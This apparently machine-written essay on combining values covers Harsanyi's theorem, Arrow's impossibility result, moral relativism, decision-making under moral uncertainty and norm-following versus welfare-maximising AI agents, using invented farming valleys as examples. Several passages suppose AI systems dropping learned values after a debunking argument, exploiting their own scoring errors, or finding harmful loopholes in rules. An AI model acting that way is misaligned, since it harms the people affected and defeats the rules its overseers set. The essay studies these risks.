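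People can agree on a probability that their combined information shows to be wrong. Mongin imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, look at it and put it back. Both draw white, but neither sees the other's ball. Each is asked how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even. Each knows their own ball was white and gives the other a 10% chance of being white, so each answers 10%. The average of their answers is also 10%. But an observer who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. Because the two people agree on the probability, the Pareto principle of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler still applies, and society must also adopt 10%.

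More recent proposals try to avoid this. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, require that a single belief could justify everyone's preference. The canal fails this test because A gains on average only if the chance of drought is above 0.6, and B only if it is below 0.4. One result by Pivato and Tchouante applies the Pareto principle only to choices that depend on events to which people with very different beliefs would give nearly the same probability, such as whether a distant decimal digit of some measurement is even. This is enough to show that welfare should combine as a weighted sum, and it leaves the choice of beliefs to other methods.

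A learner of welfare has good reason to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about objectives. If people in one valley think the river dries up when someone is miserly and people in the next valley do not, someone needs to study the river, since giving the claim a probability of one half would help neither group.

### Three valleys and a vote

A learner that combines only rankings, without numbers, faces a limit that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. With three or more options, no method that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking can meet three conditions: it ranks one option above another whenever everyone does, it ranks any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and no one person always gets their way.

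Majority voting shows the difficulty. Three valleys can afford one project between them, and each values the options as follows:

| | Hail nets | Mill | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First valley | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Second valley | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Third valley | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 5 | 6 |

Two of the three valleys prefer the nets to the mill, two prefer the mill to the road, and two prefer the road to the nets, so majority voting produces a cycle. Comparing the options' totals cannot produce a cycle, because numbers can always be ranked, and here the nets have the highest total by a wide margin.

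Arrow's result doesn't apply to the totals because they use information that rankings leave out. But the totals work only if a unit means the same in each valley. If the second valley's numbers should be ten times larger, the mill has the highest total, at 32. People who know how the learner will use their answers also have a reason to exaggerate.

### An objective with gaps

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks Arrow's constraints may not apply to AI systems, partly because such systems might be able to compare people's preferences. He is more worried by theorems about populations of different sizes. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several, one of which can be illustrated with invented numbers:

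1. Start with 1,000 people who have an excellent life, at welfare 100.
2. Raise them to 101 and add a million people at 1, whose lives are just worth living. Everyone already there is better off, so this doesn't seem worse.
3. Give everyone 2 instead. This seems at least as good, because it is equal and helps a million people at the expense of a thousand.
4. Raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is plainly better.

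The last population must then be better than the first. Yet many people are sure that no number of lives at 3 is better than a thousand excellent ones. A strong intuition supports each step, and no single ranking of populations can respect all of these intuitions. Changing the numbers at any step would not remove the conflict, since the theorem covers every choice.

Eckersley concludes that AI systems making important decisions about people's lives should not have a single, complete objective. Their objective should sometimes leave two outcomes unranked, or give only a probability that one is better. When ethical principles rank outcomes in a circle, with each better than the next and the last better than the first, he proves that at least two of the comparisons have to stay open. If only one did, the others would settle it. A system facing an open comparison could ask a person, look for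 a better option or do nothing, though he admits that none of these is ideal. He argues that learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the problem if the system still learns a complete ranking.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* draws nearly the opposite lesson. This forum post is about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal to give an AI the goals people would have if they knew more and thought better. It treats the axioms behind the weighted sum as more trustworthy than the intuition that an objective needs an extra term for equality. Sen's argument weakens this case, because an objective can satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises and still give priority to the worse off.

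The two positions also concern different choices. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, so the circle does not arise when A and B decide about a canal that does not affect who exists. It may arise when their decision changes how many children people have. Eckersley suspects that similar conflicts exist between welfare, freedom and fairness, but the theorems he uses do not prove this.

### Other ways to compromise

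Adding is only one way to combine people's gains. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compare it with the Nash product, which multiplies the gains and takes its name from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining. A third rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, picks the option that is best for whoever is worst off. The three rules can all disagree. Suppose three proposals would each save three equal groups some money on a visit to the doctor:

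| Proposal | Savings for each group | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 101, 101 | 203 | 10,201 | 1 |
| Y | 40, 70, 70 | 180 | 196,000 | 40 |
| Z | 50, 50, 50 | 150 | 125,000 | 50 |

The sum favours X, the product favours Y and the worst-off rule favours Z.

Ranking options by the product of gains has an advantage when nobody knows how to compare two societies' scales. Dividing all of B's gains by eight divides every option's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. But gains must be measured from a starting point, and if that is the present situation, this method cannot select a policy that lowers the welfare of everyone in B by 6 unless A compensates them. This protects B, but it would equally protect a mill owner who gained his position by force.

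The product also conflicts with Harsanyi's premises. Suppose a coin toss decides which valley gets a utility of 100 and which gets 1. Each valley expects 50.5 and prefers the toss to a certain 40. The product of their utilities is 100 whichever way the coin lands, but 1,600 if each gets 40. An observer who ranks outcomes by their products would therefore overrule both valleys, although they agree about the odds. Multiplying the expected utilities instead would respect the valleys' preference, but the overall ranking would violate expected utility theory.

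Moore and colleagues asked adults in the United States to choose the "best compromise" among three proposals that would save each of three groups money or time, or add years to their lives. In the main set of cases where the sum and the product disagreed, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. When participants also saw charts of the outcomes, 67% to 76% of answers matched the product. Participants also preferred the product to the worst-off rule and to a version of the sum with a penalty for inequality. Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people favoured the sum over the worst-off rule.

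The word "compromise" may have encouraged people to look for something every group could accept. Some participants also had trouble with the numbers. Without charts, only 42% picked the best proposal even when both rules agreed on it, while guessing would give 33%. And people who choose the product may still believe in adding up welfare. Multiplying gains ranks proposals the same way as adding the logarithms of the gains, so if a dollar does less good the more dollars someone has already saved, adding up welfare could lead to the same choice. That explanation is less convincing for extra years of life.

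Moore and colleagues recommend repeating the study in other cultures. If the answers differ, the learner will need a way to combine the objectives of societies that disagree about how to do so.

### Who is in the sum

Each of these rules needs a list of the people it covers, and a society's norms can be a poor guide to who belongs on it.

Some members of a society may have no say in its norms. Suppose A's average gain of 1 comes from 800 people who gain 2 each and 100 servants who lose 7 each. The total for both societies is still +300, but the servants now lose more than anyone in B. If the learner used data from only the 800 and applied their gain to everyone in A, it would score the policy at +1,200. Giving each society equal weight would not help the servants, because A's average would still hide their losses. To detect those losses, the learner needs welfare figures for individuals or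 small groups, including people who have no part in making or enforcing the norms.

Outsiders are easier to miss, because they may not appear in either society's records. If the policy also makes 500 people downstream worse off by 1 each, the total falls from +300 to −200. Even an option that everyone in A and B prefers may be bad overall, because applying the Pareto principle only to A and B leaves out everyone else. Animals raise a further problem, because if Brandt was right about the Hopi and the birds, combining two societies' objectives would mean averaging their views of how much a bird's suffering counts.

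Future people have no behaviour or norms to learn from. Eckersley warns that a system that pools living people's preferences may already have taken a side in the dispute over what we owe future people. Living people care about their grandchildren, so the learner would pick up some concern for the future, but probably less for people born in three hundred years. Suppose people in both valleys cut down the forest that holds the hillside in place, and the landslides will come long after everyone now alive has died. There may be no norm against this in either valley. To include the future people below the hillside in the sum, someone has to estimate what the landslides will do to them and decide that it counts.

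## Using local norms as evidence under moral uncertainty

Suppose the two valleys belong to a region of a hundred valleys, 70 of which forbid lending grain at interest. A farmer in the upper valley has spare grain, and a neighbour offers to borrow some and return it with a little extra after the harvest. The farmer wants to do the right thing but isn't sure which moral theory is true. How much weight should she give the 70 bans?

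That depends on what a ban is evidence of. If her own valley bans the loan, she can be fairly sure that she would lose some friends by making it. Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, starts his account of morality from this kind of prediction, in which people build a mental model that warns them when they are about to anger somebody. A ban is weaker evidence of what people want, since many of them may dislike the rule and keep it only because they expect others to enforce it. It is evidence that such loans make people's lives worse only if that harm was part of why the valleys banned them.

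Even if the loans harm people, she still has to decide whether harm is what makes an act wrong. This raises questions in metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are about and whether any are true.

### Can a whole society be wrong?

Moral realists believe that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, a society can be mistaken about morality, so its norms are fallible evidence of what is right or wrong. The best argument for realism is that a reformer who condemned slavery in a slaveholding society seems to have been right while her neighbours were wrong, which would be impossible if their norms settled the question. Realists have more trouble explaining how a society detects moral facts. If wrongness is mostly a matter of harm, the explanation is easy, because people can see children go hungry. It is much less clear what people would have to see to detect a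 duty unrelated to anyone's welfare.

Relativists think that norms partly determine what is right in a society. The philosopher Gilbert Harman distinguishes this from the trivial point that duties vary with custom, as when English and French drivers obey the law by keeping to different sides of the road. In *What is Moral Relativism?* (1978), he uses two assumptions to argue for a deeper kind of difference.

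Harman's first assumption is that a moral demand applies to a person only if they accept it (that is, they intend to act on it) or fail to accept it only because they are ignorant of some fact, haven't thought something through, or are irrational or confused. He defends this by contrasting morality with law. A law applies to everyone in its territory, whether or not they have any reason to obey, but a moral demand is supposed to give a person a compelling reason to act, and he thinks a reason must be something the person could reach by reasoning well. The second assumption is that informed and rational people can accept different demands without sharing a more basic demand that explains the difference. His examples are cruelty to animals, where he relies on Brandt's fieldwork among the Hopi, and professional criminals who have no qualms about killing for gain. If both assumptions hold, even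 the most basic moral demands that apply to people can differ from one person to another.

One objection is that if a demand applies to one person and not another, a deeper moral principle covering them both must explain why. Harman replies that the only explanation is that it is rational for one of them to accept the demand and not for the other. A bigger problem is that, on his view, the demand not to kill does not apply to a contented hired killer. Many people would sooner give up Harman's first assumption than accept that. People could still have every reason to stop the killer, but they could not say he was breaking a moral demand that applied to him.

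In the farmer's case, Harman's view implies that a ban can make lending wrong for people who accept it, but does not bind a neighbour who has thought it through and rejects it. A record of who obeys is therefore not enough to show whom the ban binds. Philosophers sometimes ask whether it was right for a medieval samurai to test a new sword on a passing stranger, given that his society approved, but in doing so they assume that the strangers approved too.

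In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) argues that relativism is part of the best explanation of the hardest moral disagreements, such as those between traditions that put relationships and community first and traditions that put individual autonomy and rights first. He thinks moralities arise because people need to cooperate and because each person needs coherent motives. Several moralities, though not all, can meet these needs well, so he concludes that there is a "bounded plurality" of true ones. On this view, if a norm has kept a community cooperating for centuries, that counts in its favor. A realist can answer that smooth cooperation between servants and masters doesn't show that their arrangement is just.

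J. L. Mackie drew a bleaker conclusion from variation in norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* explains his reasoning through his example of monogamy. It is hard to believe that one culture has access to the moral facts about marriage and another lacks it. More probably, monogamy happened to develop in one culture and not the other, and the moral views followed. In a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces, Mackie says people approve of monogamy "because they participate in a monogamous way of life". If he is right, the 70 bans may only show where people already customarily lent without interest.

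Critics reply that much of the disagreement is shallow, since societies may apply the same principle to different conditions, as the two valleys might with hail. Mackie thought this reply only partly succeeds, because people don't condemn things only by applying general principles. Many acts simply strike them as wrong, and which acts do so varies between societies. Another reply accepts that the disagreement is deep and attributes it to self-interest and false beliefs. People disagreed for thousands of years about what causes disease, but their disagreement didn't show that disease has no cause.

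All of these philosophers can agree that hunger is bad for a child. Relativists can treat a norm as evidence about welfare, as realists do, but deny that welfare settles what the farmer ought to do. Mackie could say that the loans make people miserable but deny that this gives anyone an objective reason to avoid them. So it is worth working out how much evidence the bans provide about harm, whichever view the farmer holds.

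### Seventy bans out of a hundred

Suppose a valley is slightly more likely to forbid a practice that harms welfare than one that does not, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Each ban then multiplies the odds that lending is harmful by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Each valley that permits lending multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. With 70 bans and 30 permissions, the *likelihood ratio* is

1.2⁷⁰ × 0.8³⁰ ≈ 430.

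If the farmer began with even odds, she should now be more than 99% sure that lending at interest does harm, even though each valley alone is barely more reliable than a coin toss.

Now suppose settlers from ten older villages founded the hundred valleys, and every valley has kept its founders' rule. Seven of the ten villages had a ban. The evidence then consists of ten cases, and the ratio is 1.2⁷ × 0.8³, or about 1.8. Starting from even odds, she should be only about 65% sure.

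In 1889 Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs among about 350 peoples. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of these were independent cases, since some peoples might have inherited or copied their customs from a common source. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Researchers now try to address it by choosing societies from different regions and language families, or by using family trees of languages to estimate how often a custom arose separately.

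A copied norm can still be evidence. If a valley adopted its neighbour's ban after watching families there for ten years, its decision is some evidence that the ban helped. The same is true if a valley kept an old ban that it could easily have dropped. The hundred valleys might then provide as much evidence as 30 independent ones, which would give a ratio of about 6.

One person's moral intuitions can also share a source of error. *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper, 2023) treats moral intuitions as readings from a measuring device that may be faulty. Someone who feels that eating meat for dinner is wrong has some evidence against a theory that gives animals no weight. If they later feel that a late-night meat snack is wrong too, they learn hardly anything more, because anything that distorted the first intuition would also distort the second.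 Societies can share a source of error even when they have no common ancestors. If men made the rules in all hundred valleys, for example, rules that suited men could have arisen independently in each one.

### When a majority can be trusted

The hope that many unreliable judgments can be combined into a reliable one comes from the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. But the majority in a group of 101 is wrong about 98% of the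 time if each voter is right only 40% of the time.

The valleys fail these conditions even if they are independent. They forbid harmful practices 60% of the time but permit harmless ones only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. However many valleys she consults, a majority will ban a harmless practice about half the time. If she consults 100 valleys, their norms are evidence that lending is harmful only when more than 55 ban it. If exactly 50 do, the odds that it is harmful fall to about an eighth of what they were.

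Condorcet's theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer and that everyone is voting on the same question. Mackie denied that anything is objectively wrong, so on his view "yes" cannot be the correct answer to whether lending is objectively wrong. And as Duncker argued about usury, people in a valley where only the starving borrow may not be judging the same act as people in a valley where borrowers build mills.

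### Where the probabilities come from

The result depends on the figures 0.6 and 0.5. To estimate them, the farmer would need a list of practices that she already knew to be harmful or harmless, and would count how many valleys forbid each one. But she needs a theory of welfare to draw up the list, and welfare is what she wanted to learn about from the norms. If friendship is good in itself, a loan that turns friends into creditor and debtor may be harmful even when both of them end up richer. A hedonist would call it harmful only if it made them less happy.

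The circularity matters least where theories of welfare agree. The researchers in Fiji could test food taboos against a list of toxic fish because nearly everyone thinks poisoning is bad for people. But to treat the accuracy of fish taboos as evidence about lending rules, the farmer would have to assume that both kinds of rule came about in the same way.

The bans may not be evidence that lending is harmful. Rich landowners might want their poorer neighbours to depend on gifts, and so press for a ban wherever loans would help the poor become independent. Valleys would then be more likely to forbid lending where it does good. If the probabilities of a ban where lending is harmful and where it is harmless swap places, the 70 bans favour the conclusion that lending is harmless by 430 to 1. If the valleys would punish anyone who broke a rule, and their rules arose by accident, the two probabilities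 are equal and the bans are not evidence either way.

The farmer doesn't know which account is true, so she might give a 50% chance to the account she began with and a 50% chance to one in which the proportion of bans is unrelated to harm and equally likely to be anything from none to all. The likelihood ratio then falls from 430 to about 2, even if all hundred valleys are independent. One reason is that 70 bans would be surprising under the original account, which predicts about 60 if lending is harmful and 50 if it is not. Finding out how the bans arose would help her more than visiting another hundred valleys.

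### Which norms deserve more weight

A norm is better evidence when people keep it after learning more about its effects. If people in the lower valley kept sharing after measurements showed that refusing to share doesn't make the river dry up, then the false belief that it does was not what sustained the norm. Bostrom's definition includes a mild version of this test. He defines a society's moral norms as the patterns of blame its members would show if their attitudes were slightly idealised, so condemnation that rests on a simple factual mistake doesn't reflect a real norm.

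Endorsement by the people whom a norm burdens also counts for a good deal, because they have the least reason to pretend. A ban on interest burdens lenders directly, and it burdens borrowers if nobody will lend without it. If borrowers in 70 valleys favoured the ban after seeing how people lived in the other 30, that would be impressive. Their consent is less informative if they have never met anyone who lives differently or could not safely object. Their refusal usually tells the farmer more, since complaining about a norm tends to be costly. (If Harman is right, acceptance has a second role, because it helps to decide whether the norm applies to these people at all.)

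Norms that arose independently deserve more weight for the reason Galton gave, with the reservation that separate peoples can share a bias.

A few societies with reliable norms can provide as much evidence as many societies with less reliable ones. Suppose the farmer looks only at ten independent valleys where borrowers had a real say. These valleys forbid harmful practices with probability 0.6, as before, but harmless ones with probability only 0.3. If seven of the ten have a ban, the likelihood ratio is about 24. She would need more than 50 independent ordinary valleys, with the same proportion of bans, to reach that ratio.

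### What people would want if they knew more

Some proposals would correct people's values before anyone used them. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would serve people's extrapolated wishes rather than their current ones. These are the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they would like to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these wishes are coherent, meaning that they agree, and hold back where they conflict or where the prediction is too uncertain.

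For the valleys, extrapolation would start with removing false beliefs about the river and about what neighbours privately think. The next step would be to work out what people would think of their customs after meeting people from other valleys and hearing the arguments against those customs. This approach is attractive because nobody has to settle the true theory of welfare in advance, and today's prejudices don't become permanent.

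The objection is that different societies may not converge, and Harman's work suggests why. In his view, people reason about what to do by making their intentions, desires and beliefs fit together better while changing them as little as they can. Two peoples who start far apart could each do this perfectly and remain far apart. Bostrom imagines two communities, each with the norm that everybody ought to favour that community. He suggests that both views are wrong if neither would prevail under slightly idealised conditions. He recommends that communities that must interact often work out shared norms, which will probably take some compromise and some convergence.

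The AI holds back on questions where people's wishes conflict, which may be exactly the questions on which they wanted help. Supporters can reply that the proposal never promised agreement on everything. Whether people's wishes converge may also depend on the order in which they hear the arguments, or on how much the larger society influences their growing up "together".

Another choice is how far to extrapolate. A short correction, such as telling people the facts about the river, gives results they can recognise as their own but leaves deeper prejudices in place. A longer one might remove these too. But as Bostrom remarks, people who would change their minds after a million years of careful reflection will still punish you today. Nor could anyone now check whether an AI had correctly predicted where that reflection would lead.

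### Values with a suspicious history

People who knew more would know where their values came from, and that could undermine some of those values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain evolutionary debunking arguments with an example. If you discovered that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, your belief might still be true by luck, but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it. The premises of evolutionary debunking arguments are that natural selection shaped some of our values and that it does not track moral truth. The conclusion is that those values are unjustified.

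Some of these arguments challenge particular values, such as the desire for retribution, the tendency to favor oneself, or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Others challenge all of morality. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that knowing moral truths would not have helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to them.

A debunking argument gives a reason to think that a norm would be just as likely to appear if it were wrong as if it were right. If evolution would have led nearly every society to favour its own group whether or not this is right, then finding the preference in all of a hundred societies is no evidence that it is right. This holds even if the societies developed the preference independently, because they all share the same evolutionary past.

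A learner who studies welfare may be less exposed to evolutionary debunking arguments than one who studies duty. Starvation may be painful because of evolution, but a starving child's pain is real whatever produced it. This reply doesn't cover all of welfare, though, and Dale and Saad note that some philosophers have examined debunking arguments about well-being too. If people think a long life is good for them only because ancestors who clung to life left more children, the learner's independent check on the norms also needs defending.

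Even if relativism is true, a moral view's evolutionary origins can count against it. On one version of relativism, moral facts are whatever attitudes people would settle on after informed reflection. Dale and Saad point out that people who think wasting food is always wrong might drop that view if they learned its evolutionary origins. By the relativist's own standard, that would count against the view.

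They are mainly concerned with AI systems, and argue that debunking matters whether a system aims at the moral truth, at human preferences or at the result of some fair procedure. Debunking can change which theories are credible, which preferences informed people would keep, and whose preferences should go into the procedure. A system that had correctly learned human values by inverse reinforcement learning could still abandon them later if it met a debunking argument it found convincing. It might also generalise badly. If it had learned to reject prejudice against animals because that prejudice grew out of tribal feeling, it might reject people's special concern for friends and family for the same reason.

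Dale and Saad think training a system to ignore all debunking arguments isn't a good solution, because some of them may be sound and a capable system would probably come across them anyway. They would rather the system changed its values too little than too much, as long as people can correct it afterwards. Almost any powerful system could become dangerous by responding badly to a debunking argument, though responding well wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous system safe. In the valleys, this caution could mean keeping a norm that harms the servants.

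### A loan that may be wrong

The farmer can't wait for philosophers to settle all this, because her neighbour needs grain for planting. Suppose her valley has a ban, and her credence, or degree of confidence, is 0.8 in a welfare view on which the loan would do some good. She has a credence of 0.2 in a view on which she owes it to her neighbours to keep the rules they live by. Call an option's score on a moral view its *choiceworthiness*:

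| | Credence | Make the loan | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare view | 0.8 | +10 | 0 |
| Duty view | 0.2 | −50 | 0 |

One method, called My Favourite Theory, is to act on the view she finds most credible, which means making the loan. Another is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather and maximise *expected choiceworthiness*. The loan scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so under this method she should refuse.

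My Favourite Theory is simple, but it ignores the stakes. Under it, she should make the loan even if the duty view scored it at −5,000. Expected choiceworthiness accounts for the stakes and is, according to Hänni and Popper, the standard position, but it can be very sensitive to small changes in credence. The loan becomes the better option once her credence in the welfare view passes five sixths, so a debunking argument that raised her credence from 0.8 to 0.85 would change the answer. My Favourite Theory would give the same answer at both credences.

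Taking stakes into account has a disturbing consequence that philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose she were 99.9% sure of the welfare view, but a strange sect had persuaded her to give 0.001 credence to a view that scores the loan at −10,000. The loan's expected score would be 9.99 − 10 = −0.01, which is negative only because of the sect's view.

If Mackie is right that nothing is objectively right or wrong, neither option scores higher than the other. If she gives this possibility a credence of 0.3 and reduces the other two credences in proportion, the loan's score changes from −2 to −1.4, and she should still refuse. But My Favourite Theory would give her no guidance if she came to find Mackie's view the most credible.

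Some philosophers reject both methods and hold that what people should do doesn't depend on their beliefs or evidence. On this view, the farmer should do whatever the true theory requires, even if she has every reason to think it false. Dale and Saad object that evidence ought to guide action, and it is hard to see how she could follow this advice.

### Ten of what?

The calculation assumes that a point on the welfare view is worth the same as a point on the duty view. Comparing points across theories raises the same difficulty as comparing welfare between two people. Halving all the duty view's scores doesn't change how it ranks options and gambles, but it changes the loan's expected score to 8 − 5 = +3, so the farmer should then lend.

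Comparing moral theories is arguably harder than comparing the welfare of two hungry people, whose similar bodies provide a benchmark. A theory about welfare and a theory about duty may have nothing in common that could serve as one.

One remedy is to rescale the theories so that their scores have the same variance. If the farmer looks only at the two options in front of her, this makes the gap between lending and refusing equally large under both theories, so she always follows the one in which she has more credence. This gives the same result as My Favourite Theory and discards the information about stakes that she wanted to use. She could instead measure the variance across many possible decisions, which would allow some choices to matter more than others under a given theory, but the answer would depend on which decisions she included.

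### A parliament in the head

Another approach avoids a common scale by imagining a negotiation. In a *moral parliament*, an idea from Bostrom and Toby Ord, each moral view has delegates in proportion to the credence it deserves. The farmer's parliament has eight delegates for the welfare view and two for the duty view. In a majority vote, the eight would always win. One version therefore makes an option's chance of winning proportional to its votes, so that the two duty delegates have something to bargain with.

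Suppose the parliament also has to decide whether to put hail nets on a ridge where custom forbids building. The nets score +100 on the welfare view and −5 on the duty view. Without a deal, each proposal has an 80% chance of passing. The welfare delegates expect 8 points from the loan and 80 from the nets, for a total of 88, and the duty delegates expect −40 and −4, for a total of −44. If they agree to refuse the loan and build the nets, the welfare delegates get 100 points and the duty delegates get −5. Both groups prefer this deal, and they can reach it without deciding how a welfare point compares with a duty point.

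The parliament has problems of its own. Somebody must decide what goes on the agenda, and a delegate could gain by threatening to block things they don't care about. It is also hard to predict what imaginary negotiators would agree to.

Dale and Saad propose a parliament of actual AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. They suggest a test in which three copies of the language model GPT-4, one utilitarian, one committed to strict duties and one defending common sense, read invented evidence that the badness of early death is an evolutionary illusion, then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly bigger budget. An argument that sways one member may not sway the others, and the parliament would then do nothing, which is usually easier to put right than a killing. This protection depends on the members making different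 mistakes, but three copies of one model might all make the same mistake, as might the people of a hundred valleys who share the same ancestors.

### Harsanyi's theorem again

Hänni and Popper argue that Harsanyi's theorem also applies to one person's moral views. If the views and the person meet its premises, the person must act as if maximising a weighted sum of the views' scores, with no negative weights.

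The theorem requires a single pair of weights to fit all the farmer's decisions, but it doesn't tell her what the weights are. It allows her either to lend or to refuse, since she should lend if the welfare view's weight is more than five times the duty view's and refuse if it is less. But suppose she makes the loan and, on the same day, refuses to break another rule where the scores are +10 and −30. The loan implies that the welfare view has more than five times the weight of the duty view, while the refusal implies that it has at most three times the weight, so no single pair of weights fits both decisions.

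Maximising expected choiceworthiness passes this test, with credences as the weights. My Favourite Theory also passes, with a weight of 1 on one view and 0 on the rest, but it can fail when a person's favourite view changes over time. Someone might follow the welfare view this year, when the choice matters a great deal on the duty view, and follow the duty view next year, when the choice matters a great deal on the welfare view. Following them in the opposite order would have been better on both views.

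Bargaining by the Nash product fails when a person bargains over each decision separately. In Hänni and Popper's example, two views are equally credible and the starting point is zero. One option is worth 1 to the first view and 0 to the second, and the other option has the reverse values. The Nash solution is to toss a coin, which is best only if the two views have equal weight. If the first option becomes worth 2 to the first view, the solution is still a coin toss, but this is now best only if the second view has twice the weight of the first. Bargaining over all the decisions together, as the farmer's parliament did with the loan and the nets, can avoid losses from missed trades.

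The argument is persuasive only if moral views resemble people with utilities, and not all of them do. Hänni and Popper admit that their method has difficulty with theories that rank options without specifying how much better one is than another. An absolute prohibition does not fit either. If the duty view forbids lending at interest however large the benefit, no finite score such as −50 can represent it.

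## Choosing between the local norm and the learned objective

An absolute ban on lending is hard to express as a score because most norms only separate acceptable conduct from unacceptable conduct, leaving people free to choose within the acceptable part. A learned welfare objective ranks every option, including the forbidden ones. Suppose a machine built to work in the upper valley learns both the valley's norms and a welfare objective. Whenever the objective favours something the norms forbid, the machine needs a way to decide which to follow.

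### Two kinds of agent

One evening the machine has to bring a widow a sack of barley. It has five plans:

| Plan | Learned welfare score | Do the norms allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut across a neighbour's sprouting field | 50.4 | No |
| Take a sack from the nearest barn without asking | 50.3 | No |
| Go by the road | 50.1 | Yes |
| Go by the river path | 50.0 | Yes |
| Wait for a cart | 49.2 | Yes |

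A *welfare-maximising agent* picks the plan with the highest score, which already counts the trampled barley, so it crosses the field. A *norm-following agent* may use any of the last three plans and has no norm-based reason to prefer one. Some norms, such as the duty to feed a neighbour after hail, require action, but even these usually leave open which sack to bring and when. A third design combines the two by choosing the highest-scoring plan that the norms allow, which here is the road.

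The welfare-maximising agent depends heavily on the accuracy of its scores. Suppose it has a hundred plans that are each really worth 10, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. It will pick the plan it overrates most, expect about 22 and get 10. This does no harm here because the plans are equally good. But the agent's largest errors probably concern things that nobody in the valley has tried, and some of those may be terrible. Norms rule out many of the terrible ones, but only those that resemble something people have already had reason to forbid.

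### Knowing what not to do

The AI researcher Rohin Shah divides value learning into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He expects ordinary AI research to keep improving at the first, and thinks catastrophes come from failing at the second. A system that followed human norms might therefore be safe enough even if nobody had worked out what makes a life go well. People would stay in charge, use such systems as tools, and take their time over that question.

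Shah also thinks norms are easier to learn than values. People don't fully know their own values, but children learn not to litter or take other people's things, so learning norms is clearly possible. Researchers can also check a machine's answers, because they know many norms themselves. A machine might infer some norms from the state of a room, since a clean carpet suggests that people don't walk on it in muddy shoes. Learning norms may still be harder for machines than for children, as it was for the language models that copied pointless sonnets.

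Shah claims only that norm-following is easier than learning values well enough to leave a machine unsupervised, not that it is easier than other approaches to safety, such as building systems that accept correction. Current methods also need a quantity to maximise, and norm-following is hard to express as one. And a machine that pursues a goal within fixed rules may find the nearest harmful plan that no rule covers. For example, a machine forbidden to cross a field might knock down the wall beside it. Shah thinks this problem is very likely if the norms never change, but perhaps manageable if they change as fast as the world does.

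Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield reach a similar view by comparing reward functions to contracts. Every contract has gaps, which law and custom fill. Someone who hires a cleaner, for example, does not write down that the cleaner must not break the vases. A machine's reward function also has gaps, because its designer can't foresee every situation, but the machine may have no information about the customs that would fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can work out how a community would judge an action, whatever its norms are.

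Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, calls this ability *normative competence*. She claims that a person dropped into any community at any time in history could work out its rules, and she advises paying attention to what people punish as well as what they do. She also emphasizes institutions, from talk around a fire to elders and courts, because somebody has to settle unclear cases. A constitution that promises "due process" gives little guidance until there is a procedure for deciding what the phrase requires. In her view, the groups that did well had institutions that kept the rules stable enough to plan around but could still change them.

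The argument from contracts also counts against relying on a learned objective alone. An objective inferred from two valleys has gaps where neither valley's experience applies, and the machine will fill them with whatever its formula happens to give.

### Five points for compliance

A designer might give norms their own weight in the objective. Suppose the objective scores an outcome by the total welfare of four people, plus 5 points if everyone complies with a norm. An outcome with compliance where each person has a welfare of 9 scores 36 + 5 = 41, while one without compliance where each has 10 scores 40. The agent prefers the first outcome, although all four people are worse off in it.

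A smaller bonus would not solve the problem. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, proved a theorem about any function that gives a number to each complete description of the world. Suppose the function depends on something besides individuals' utilities, and its value changes continuously with the amount of some one good. Then it will sometimes rank one outcome above another even though everybody prefers the other. The proof can go like this:

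1. Take two outcomes in which everyone is equally well off but which the function ranks differently, say because people comply with the norm in only one of them. Some such pair must exist, or the function would depend on welfare alone.
2. In the lower-ranked outcome, give everyone a little more of a good they all want, such as barley. Everyone is now better off there than in the higher-ranked outcome.
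3. If the extra amount is small enough, continuity ensures that the score rises too little to change the order. The function still favours the outcome that everybody likes less.

With a compliance bonus of only 0.01 and everyone at 9, the scores are 36.01 with compliance and 36 without. Raising each person by 0.001 in the outcome without compliance brings its score to 36.004, which is still lower.

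The continuity assumption rules out an agent that uses compliance only to break exact ties in welfare, because one extra grain of barley for everyone would reverse that agent's ordering. The agent never goes against a unanimous preference, but exact ties are so rare that the norm would hardly ever affect its choices. Treating the norm as absolute doesn't avoid the conflict either, because an agent that never breaks the norm will leave all four people at 9 when they could have had 10.

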